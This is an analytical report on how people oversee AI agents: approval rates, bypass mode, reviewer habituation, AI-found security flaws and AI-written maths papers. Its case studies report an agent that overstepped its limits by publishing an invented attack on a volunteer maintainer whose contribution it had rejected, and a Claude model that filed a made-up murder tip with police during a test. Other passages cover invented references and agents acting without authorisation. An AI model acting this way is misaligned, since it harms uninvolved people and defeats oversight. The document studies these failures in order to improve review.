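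People seemed less involved in more complex tasks. Claude classified 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, as having human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. If the pattern is real, people are least involved in the tasks where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

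### Prompts, plans and bypass mode

By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve these requests reflexively.

The amount of information on the screen could also explain some of the gap. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show one raw command on a single line, while plans are among the most informative things users see. People may approve a command because they can't tell what it will do. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), approvals of unsafe requests fell from 55.0% to 24.2% when the prompts gave more information.

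People also have more reasons to reject a plan than a single harmless action. A programmer may want a different design or may have changed her mind about what to build, but she has no reason to refuse a request to list the files in a folder.

A 39% rejection rate also does not prove that people read plans carefully. Felder and colleagues cite a deployment of another coding system, HULA, in which engineers approved 82% of plans. Of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed, five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the result instead. One said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes.

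Many users no longer see some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which turns the prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands in advance. 5% allowed every command outright, and another 43% allowed any Python script or something similar, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that still reached a person.

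People use bypass mode partly because agents ask for approval so often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. Because the reports cover only problems, they can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, but they suggest that asking too often can leave people with less protection than asking rarely.

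### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the damage done under manual approval with that done when its classifier checked each action. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

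At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the classifier-checked ones. The share was higher for manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The result fits the study of 1,053 testers, but nobody assigned sessions to a method at random. The classifier was still optional, and the people who turned it on may have been more skilled or used it for safer work. Or they may have used it for longer and riskier tasks, in which case the comparison would understate its advantage.

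Another problem is that Anthropic calculated both percentages from flagged sessions only, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose manual approval and the classifier each covered 10,000 sessions, of which 12 were seriously harmful, and the system flagged every harmful one. If it flagged 190 manually approved sessions and 500 classifier-checked sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both methods were equally safe. These counts are hypothetical, as Anthropic does not report the real ones.

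A proper test would randomly assign willing users to manual approval or the classifier, then count serious harm across all their sessions. The flagged sessions do show that people using manual approval still suffered serious damage they had not asked for.

### What practitioners say they check

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 recruited more broadly. Of the survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions, which allowed multiple answers.

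| What respondents said | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They sometimes reduce or skip reading the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |
| They have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| They step back after the agent has performed reliably several times | 31.8% |
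| They approve requests by default | 20.6% |

Most respondents try to save their attention for dangerous requests. If they succeed, they could have a very high approval rate and still carefully check the few requests that need it. The testers who let most dangerous commands through are a reason to doubt that respondents always succeed.

Respondents skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following it too closely would turn them from someone who benefits from AI into its maintainer. Skipping the reasoning may be harmless if people check something better instead, and 73.9% of the full sample said they manually reviewed the agent's changes. It is more worrying when they don't review the changes either. Another interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would read none of the code, test whether it worked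 and ship it.

Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. The answers are also self-reported, and people may not notice or admit that they have become less careful. The researchers think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher than 33.6%.

Interviews from the previous summer raise doubts about how closely people watch agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers rarely monitored an agent live and mostly reviewed its work afterwards. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an unusually long run. A user can stop an agent that has run too long without reading anything it did,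 so this supervision differs from the active monitoring that Anthropic infers from rising interruptions.

Many of these developers also judged the finished work partly by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. This was risky, because agents in Felder and colleagues' tests failed to carry out many of the requests in approved plans. The developers checked some kinds of work more closely than others. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

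### Reviewers of agent-written code over seven months

Code review on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and develop software, is closer to a press office's pre-release review because an agent proposes a finished change and a person decides whether to add it to the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes between January and July 2025. Felder and colleagues cite the study as evidence that repeated exposure to agents' work is associated with more approvals and fewer comments.

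Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half and found that approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines.

The approval rates are lower than the 97% for single prompts partly because the two are counted differently. Most of the reviews that didn't approve a change only commented on it, without formally requesting another version. By the end, reviewers requested changes in 5.6% of cases, not far above the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse.

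Yu and colleagues found that approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' changes had not become smaller, so size does not explain the rise. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the calendar date did.

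Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload best explains their findings. They argue that reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely, but these reviewers commented less. That inference is shaky because people usually comment on a line when something is wrong with it, so better code should attract fewer comments even from an equally careful reviewer. Developers updated the agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. If the code improved, it was reasonable to approve more of it.

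The median gap between an agent's proposal and a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of this was probably waiting time, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a colleague, weakens the case for habituation. It analysed 10,104 comments by these reviewers. Although they commented less often over time, the average length of their comments barely changed, from 17.6 to 17.5 words, and the comments remained just as varied, technical and likely to ask for something specific. Habituation should have made them shorter, vaguer or more repetitive. The results don't rule it out, however, because a reviewer who approves most changes with little scrutiny could still comment carefully on the few they read closely.

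### Earned trust or habituation

These findings have two possible explanations. People may be learning from experience what an agent does well and no longer checking work that doesn't need it, so their trust becomes better calibrated. Or they may have approval fatigue and would approve a harmful request too. Both can be true of the same person. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees paid less attention after the agent had performed reliably several times, but also "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research showing that different underlying states can produce the same pattern of reliance.

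A high approval rate can't distinguish between the two accounts because it mixes the reviewer's attention with the quality of the requests. With the share of bad requests *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f* from the rule for when review pays, the approval rate is

1 − *p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *f*

Two reviewers who never refuse a good request can both approve 97% of requests. In the first reviewer's queue, 3% of requests are bad, and the reviewer refuses them all. In the second's, 20% are bad, and the reviewer refuses only 15% of those, letting through 170 bad requests in every 1,000 reviewed.

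In March 2026, OpenAI tested an automated reviewer on its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that needed permission to go beyond the agent's restricted workspace. Fatigue can't explain that rate, because an automated reviewer doesn't get tired. Most of the requests were presumably harmless.

A rising approval rate is also ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues quote an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% for single prompts. An increase to 97% means that the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%. This could be because agents improved or users grew tired. Cautious users may also have switched to the classifier, leaving the manual prompts to people who approve more readily.

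Other data could separate the two accounts.

| What to measure | If people have learned when to trust the agent | If they approve out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by type of request | Fall where the agent is reliable, but not where it is unreliable | Fall for every type |
| Detection of seeded errors as experience grows | Holds steady or improves | Falls |
| Behaviour after the agent gets worse | People check more once they see failures | People keep approving as before |
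| Errors found later in approved work | Stay rare as checking declines | Increase, unless the agent improves enough to hide the decline |

Yu and colleagues found that, among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for Codex, Copilot and Devin. The similar increases could mean that reviewers were growing used to agents in general and no longer judging each on its record. But the groups were small, approval of a fourth agent fell, and the first three may all have improved at the same time.

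The best evidence on seeded errors is that testers caught a smaller share of them as they saw more prompts. This suggests habituation, but the evidence covers only a single session, not months of work.

People also need to find out when the agent was wrong for experience to improve their judgement. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who were told the correct answers adjusted their reliance to the AI's reliability. Without that feedback, the AI still changed unsure participants' minds 89% of the time in the final trials. Their trust started high and grew little with use.

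Programmers often get feedback quickly, because faulty code may fail when they run it. A press officer at a utility may never hear that a figure in a briefing was wrong, and could take a year without complaints as proof that the agent is reliable. For her to learn whether her trust is justified, the utility would have to check a sample of the briefings she approved against the original records and tell her what it found.

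## Review queues at scale: security reports and mathematical papers

When agents produce more work than an organisation's staff can check, the organisation can hold the work back until someone has checked it, or send it out and leave the checking to whoever receives it. Anthropic has done both with security flaws its models find in other people's software. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, with a warning that some might contain errors.

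### From a model's finding to a repair

Since February 2026, Anthropic has used Claude models, mainly Claude Mythos Preview, to look for security vulnerabilities in open-source software. The maintainers of these projects are often volunteers.

Anthropic (2026) explains on its public dashboard how a finding reaches maintainers. A model adds a possible flaw, or candidate, to a list. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report. The maintainer receives the report privately and releases a patch if the flaw needs one. Anthropic publishes the details later, so that users have time to install the patch before attackers learn about the flaw. Some candidates bypass the firms and go straight to the maintainer.

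The table compares the November counts with those that Anthropic (2026) published in May.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
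| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". Between May and November, the firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day while the models added about 91. These rates are approximate because the May figures cover only Mythos Preview. The share of candidates reviewed rose from 8% to 17%, but the number waiting grew from 21,119 to 31,590. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, estimated in June that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear at the spring pace. At the firms' average pace since then, the November backlog would take more than three years to clear, even if the models found nothing new.

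Hiring more reviewers would not be enough. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reviewed reports. Some of the rest were duplicates or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are still unreported because of limited capacity. Maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to how recent the reports were and partly to unannounced patches. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding work to an overloaded system.

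Waiting for review also has a downside, because maintainers may fix a bug before they receive the report. In September, Garrity (2026) counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

### Why 94% may not hold for the rest

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but those findings were not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritises flaws that look severe. In May, the model had rated 27% of all candidates as high or critical, and these made up about nine in ten of the findings that people had assessed. Reviewers had looked at 28% of the candidates rated high or critical and about 1% of the others.

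Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a warning from the security company Echo that the May rate may describe only the best candidates. If 60% of the unreviewed candidates in November were real, only 66% of all candidates would be, even though the firms had confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. The unreviewed candidates might also be real just as often as the reviewed ones. Reviewing a random sample of them would help settle this. Without one, the rise from 90.8% to 94.2% could come from better models or from better selection.

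Anthropic's definition of "real" is also broader than a maintainer might expect, because it includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix (*About this dashboard*, 2026). *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a pilot in which security testers assessed 97 serious findings. They judged only one invalid, but another 11 duplicated known issues or other findings. So 99% were real, but only 88% met Anthropic's standard for reporting.

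Anthropic lowered its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings. Some maintainers had presumably received reports of the same flaw more than once. Reviewing reports one at a time does little to prevent this, because a reviewer can correctly confirm both copies.

Garrity gives two other reasons to doubt the confirmation rate. In September, Anthropic's public ledger of findings listed 247 as withdrawn or duplicate and 202 as fixed. That is weak evidence, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to its details creates a new one. The second reason is stronger. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but only one was a vulnerability. Three were false and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings can't overturn a rate based on thousands, but they suggest that accuracy may vary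 a lot between projects.

### Severity ratings did worse

By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Maintainers gave even lower severity ratings. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and maintainers put 51.3% there. Help Net Security describes 27 published flaws. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but only one of the eight kept that rating.

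These results are much worse than an earlier figure. WaveSpeed, a technology vendor, says Anthropic reported in April that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Those experts may have worked from much the same information as the model, or the first 198 reports may have been unusually clear cases.

A reviewer can often confirm that a flaw is real by running the code and seeing it fail, but the flaw's severity depends on how people install and use the software, which the code may not show. Mythos found a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running computing tasks, that let an attacker control other users' tasks, and rated it critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Similarly, an agent at the water utility could correctly report a broken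 valve but wrongly call it an emergency because it didn't know that engineers had already shut off that pipe.

An outside firm has only some of this local knowledge. It is well placed to check whether a finding is real, but the maintainer who receives the report can usually judge better how much the finding matters. Maintainers who work through reports in the order of the model's ratings will often start with the wrong ones.

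### How human confirmation became optional

In its current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic says that each report "generally" reflects a flaw that a human security researcher has confirmed. There have been many exceptions, and by November 63% of reports had gone to maintainers without the firms' independent check.

Anthropic has also changed how it describes these direct reports. In May, it labelled them "at their request" and explained that they went to maintainers who had specifically asked for unreviewed findings. By November, it had dropped the label and said that direct reporting "also" happens when maintainers ask. This implies that Anthropic sometimes reports directly for other reasons, which it does not give.

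On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which gives projects that join free scans and reports that are "fully model-generated, without human review or triage" (quoted in Cornelißen, *OSS Scanner*, 2026). Anthropic explained in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed only about 6,000. Cornelißen objects that the service solves Anthropic's problem, but solves the maintainers' problem only if they have time to check the reports. Anthropic partly accepts this. It describes the service as intended for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and it lets them pause the service or leave.

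In November, Anthropic shortened the time maintainers have before it publishes a flaw. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for others, starting with reports sent in January 2027. Anthropic argues that other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it private for three months no longer protects users. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that Project Zero, Google's team that looks for vulnerabilities, plans to reach a 30-day deadline by January 2028.

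The shorter deadlines don't apply to findings that nobody has reviewed, so human review now also determines whether a maintainer has to work to a deadline. This seems fair, since a sender who wants to hurry a maintainer should first make sure that the problem is real.

Thirty days may still be too short for a busy project. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. A volunteer who received five at once and fixed them one after another would need ten weeks. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that some serious reports have already remained open past a 90-day deadline. Anthropic will work out longer timelines for software that is hard to update, and it promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings.

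### What maintainers say

Some maintainers want the unreviewed reports. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, told Pogorelec that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's, including the raw model output, were as good as reports written by people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can run it and confirm the flaw immediately. Other maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

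The curl project, led by Daniel Stenberg, used to receive security reports that described functions and crashes that did not exist, and in February 2026 it stopped paying rewards for reports. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he writes that such reports have practically disappeared since the spring. curl has received hundreds of reports in recent months, all written with some help from AI, and they are typically accurate. He still finds them far too long, and he writes that AI, like human reporters, remains poor at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability.

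Stenberg takes hours to days to assess a report, and higher-quality reports take longer, according to his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). Once he has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. He can't ignore the reports, because some describe real dangers to curl's users. A more accurate agent can therefore increase the total time that recipients spend checking, since fewer of its reports are obviously worthless.

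His experience with invented reports may not be typical. A Linux Foundation survey, which Zorz (2026) covers in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, found that poor AI-written submissions hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, questions whether outsiders' reports still deserve special treatment. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), he argues that maintainers once owed reporters a prompt reply because the reporters supplied rare insight. Now maintainers can run the same models themselves, and the hard part is working out which findings are real. If he is right, a stranger who forwards unchecked output saves maintainers little more than the cost of running the model. He also doubts that outsiders can help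 much with the checking unless the maintainer already trusts them, which is a reason for senders to use reviewers with a track record.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI posted manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by a model it had not released. OpenAI cautioned in the accompanying notes that results without a computer-checked version might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). It withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

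OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because of one wrong sign. The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two failed because they relied on a related construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

That makes 17 manuscripts with some correction, or 2.4% of the total. This is a minimum, because few people can have read much of the collection in the three days before that report. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many errors remain in the manuscripts without computer-checked proofs.

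A campaign group of professional mathematicians, whose name translates as the Human Mathematics Association, objected that nobody had asked for the work. It called the mass release a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Fields Medalist Terence Tao reposted the statement. OpenAI replied that it welcomes scrutiny and will correct errors or withdraw papers it cannot repair. Mathematicians who advise the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

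### What a proof checker replaces

According to Chen, the manuscripts had not all been checked to the same degree. OpenAI's warning about errors concerned the results without a computer-checked version. Lean, a widely used proof checker, is a program that reads a theorem and its proof written as code and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier results and rules of logic.

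If a manuscript comes with a proof that Lean has accepted, mathematical referees don't have to search that proof for a faulty step, which is the slowest part of their work. None of the human reviewers in the experiments came close to detecting errors as reliably as Lean does. Lean also has no equivalent of approval fatigue, so it checks the hundredth proof as strictly as the first.

Somebody still has to read the statement, because Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the intended one. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgot this could "prove" that *a* − *b* is never negative, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. The reader also has to check the definitions behind the statement, whether the proof relies on unproved assumptions (Lean can list them), and whether the manuscript claims more than the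 code proves. This usually takes much less time than checking the proof, though a statement in an advanced field can depend on many definitions.

A proof can also be checked without anyone understanding it. Mathematicians still have to work out why the theorem is true, whether the method is new and where else it might be useful. Someone who only wants to apply the theorem may not need any of this. But the Human Mathematics Association wants a science centred on human understanding, so its objection would still apply even if all 722 manuscripts had checked proofs.

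Similarly, a working exploit in a security report proves that a flaw exists but not that it is serious. A press office could have software compare every street name in a notice with the incident log. The software would catch "Mill Road" where the log has "Mill Street", but a person would still have to notice if the log was out of date or the notice didn't tell residents what to do.

### Who pays when the recipient checks

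Producing findings can cost far less than checking them. Stenberg's slides include an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times as much as the scan. A company that scans its own software pays for both the scan and the review, while an outsider who scans a volunteer project and forwards every finding pays only for the scan.

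A sender's review saves the recipient more time when more of the findings are false. Suppose a maintainer receives 100 unreviewed findings and spends four hours on each. If 60 are real, prior review would have saved her 160 hours. If 94 are real, it would have saved her only 24 hours, and the real findings would still take 376. When the model is very accurate, then, the sender's review protects recipients mainly by slowing the flow of reports. A sender who stops reviewing needs another limit, such as an agreed number of reports a week.

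Senders have little reason to count these hours, because the rule for deciding when review is worthwhile includes only the losses that the organisation chooses to count. If an author doesn't check a paper, each mathematician who wants to build on the result has to check it separately, so work that the author could have done once for every reader may be repeated many times.

Maintainers who leave a security report unread may leave their users open to attack, whereas mathematicians can ignore a manuscript without harming anyone. An unrequested report therefore puts more pressure on its recipient than an unrequested theorem does. Consent is more important in security for this reason, and OSS Scanner asks for it.

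A recipient's consent is only useful if they can check the work without much effort or expense. OpenSSL's engineers can run an exploit and quickly see whether a flaw is real. If the water utility let its agent email landlords about every suspected leak, it would save its engineers time, but each landlord would have to pay a plumber to find out whether the agent was right. The utility should check those warnings before sending them.

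## Cases where unchecked output reached the public or senior officials

When nobody inside an organisation catches an error, the people who receive the output may have to. An Australian academic spotted invented references in a government report. An American programmer discovered that an AI agent had published an attack on him, and a Philadelphia police website marked another agent's made-up murder tip as spam. In Britain, a police force gave a safety committee a report mentioning a football match that never happened, and its chief constable then told MPs that AI had played no part in the report.

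### The football match that never happened

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police recommended giving visiting fans no tickets for a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group, a committee that advises on large public events, agreed. The decision drew heavy criticism, so the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing and said the group would use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

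In that report, supplied on 24 October, the police stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. West Ham actually played the Greek club Olympiacos that day. Sir Andy Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reported his findings to the home secretary in a letter, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. His team had reviewed about 200 documents and conducted 20 interviews. One interviewee from the force told the team that the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search, and called it "an AI hallucination".

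Copilot was an assistant in this case, not an agent. It answered a question but could not send the answer to anyone. People put the answer into the report, then approved and delivered the report.

The invented match reached officials who were about to reconsider the ban, and the chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". It did not cause the original ban, because the group had made that decision eight days before the police delivered the report.

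The force has a dedicated intelligence structure for validating this kind of material, which might have caught the error, but Cooke found that some of the report's contents had not passed through it. The officer responsible for intelligence on the operation took no part in preparing the report. The operation's tactical commander wrote it, and the most senior level of the force approved it, although it had not had a proper quality check. Cooke does not specify whether the West Ham match was among the material that bypassed the intelligence staff, but anyone could have disproved it quickly by checking a public fixture list.

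Cooke listed eight inaccuracies, including the match, and does not link the other seven to AI. According to the report, 5,000 police officers were on the streets of Amsterdam when Maccabi played there in 2024, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing innocent people into the river, but the Dutch police said that the person in the water was a Maccabi supporter and that members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in. This mistake was far more serious than a wrong fixture, because the committee had to decide how dangerous the visitors were. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessments.

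If reviewers had been required to check only AI-generated text, they would have removed the West Ham match but left in the canal story. Reviewers need to check a briefing's important claims, whatever their source.

The report's errors also spread to the force's public statements. An officer told the inspectors that the force had drawn its main media messages from the report, and Cooke found that the force had misled the public as a result. Even a press office that reviews its statements carefully can repeat an error from an internal document it trusts.

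### Twelve weeks to establish that AI was involved

The report leaked, and on 23 November *The Sunday Times* questioned its accuracy after speaking to the Dutch police. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and on 6 January 2026 he told MPs the same. Later that month he wrote to the MPs to correct himself, saying he had believed the West Ham match came from a Google search. Cooke sent his letter on 14 January, 82 days after the police delivered the report. The same day, the home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired two days later.

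Guildford could have been sincere when he denied using AI. Copilot can look like an ordinary search tool, and staff who don't recognise something as AI output won't apply the rules for it. A senior officer who relies on what colleagues tell him then repeats their mistake with more authority.

Cooke criticised the force for keeping its records badly and writing them up long after the events. One officer had turned his handwritten notes of the meeting with the Dutch police into an email and then thrown the notes away. If the report had listed the source beside each claim, a reviewer would have seen "Copilot" next to the West Ham match before the report went out, and Guildford could have given MPs the right answer the first time.

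### Invented references in a paid report

A government that commissions a report from a consultancy usually expects the consultancy to check it. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the 237-page report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist, and Rudge found about 20 errors in the report, including references to nonexistent academic papers and a made-up quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

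Deloitte confirmed some references were wrong. A corrected version appeared on 3 October, about three months after the original, and disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI tool. The tool probably caused the errors, because language models often invent plausible books and papers. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

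Both organisations could have checked the references before publication. A junior employee spending three minutes on each of the original report's 141 sources would have finished in about seven hours, at a tiny cost compared with the fee. Reading the report for its argument would not have exposed the errors, since an invented title looks much like a real one. Rudge noticed the book because he happened to know the supposed author's work, and a department can't count on having such a reader.

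Rudge pointed out that when the references were corrected, several new sources replaced some of the invented ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had never been based on any particular source. A reviewer who finds a false reference should therefore ask where the claim came from before looking for a real paper to support it.

The department could recover money from Deloitte because it had a contract, but jobseekers affected by the system, who had as much interest in an accurate review, had no such remedy.

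### An agent that published an attack on a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting tool Matplotlib, tells his story in a series of posts that begins with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Matplotlib, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month, had been struggling with a flood of poor AI-written code, so it required every contribution to have a human behind it who could show that they understood the change. In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

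The agent then researched his past work, searched the internet for his personal information, and published an article titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The article accused him of prejudice and insecurity and, he writes, presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh worried less about people who knew the background than about an employer's AI that might find the article years later and report that he was a bigot.

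The agent's operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement on The Shamblog. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was supposed to find bugs, propose fixes and write frequent blog posts about its work.

Nobody reviewed those posts. The operator wrote that the blog let them read about the agent's work instead of receiving messages from it. They were therefore using a public website as a monitoring log, so strangers could read each post as soon as the operator could. A private log would have given the operator the same information without exposing anyone else.

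The agent reported some of the comments it received, so the operator could have approved its replies, but the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After the article drew complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after publication.

The operator's precautions mostly protected the operator. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's personal data. The only protection for the people it wrote about was a file of instructions, which told the agent not to be "an asshole" but also to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". The agent could follow some of those instructions and break others in a single post. Keeping the blog's password from the agent would have been a much firmer limit, because the agent could then have written the article but not published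 it.

The operator's account may not be true. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an AI. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a long break, and it published long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them. But the operator was anonymous, had an obvious reason to play down their part, and provided no activity logs. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the context suggests that the operator left out a "not".

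The agent published an apology within the same 59 hours, but the attack stayed online. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent stopped posting on GitHub, the platform where it had proposed the change. The operator never gave a name, and Shambaugh called their apology half-hearted. He had no one to complain to until the operator chose to contact him, whereas an organisation that publishes something false about a person usually has an address for complaints.

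Shambaugh reports on The Shamblog that the technology publication Ars Technica ran an article about the case that included quotations from him that AI had made up. Ars Technica retracted the article. An editor could have found the problem before publication by searching for each quotation in Shambaugh's post, which is much easier than judging whether the whole article seemed right.

### A false murder tip

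The Philadelphia case began as a test at Anthropic. The company's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes this case and others in which Claude models acted on real websites when they should not have. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One of the pages described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police.

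The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty, asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, and submitted the form. The police recorded the submission at 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July, when few offices would have had anyone watching an agent's activity live.

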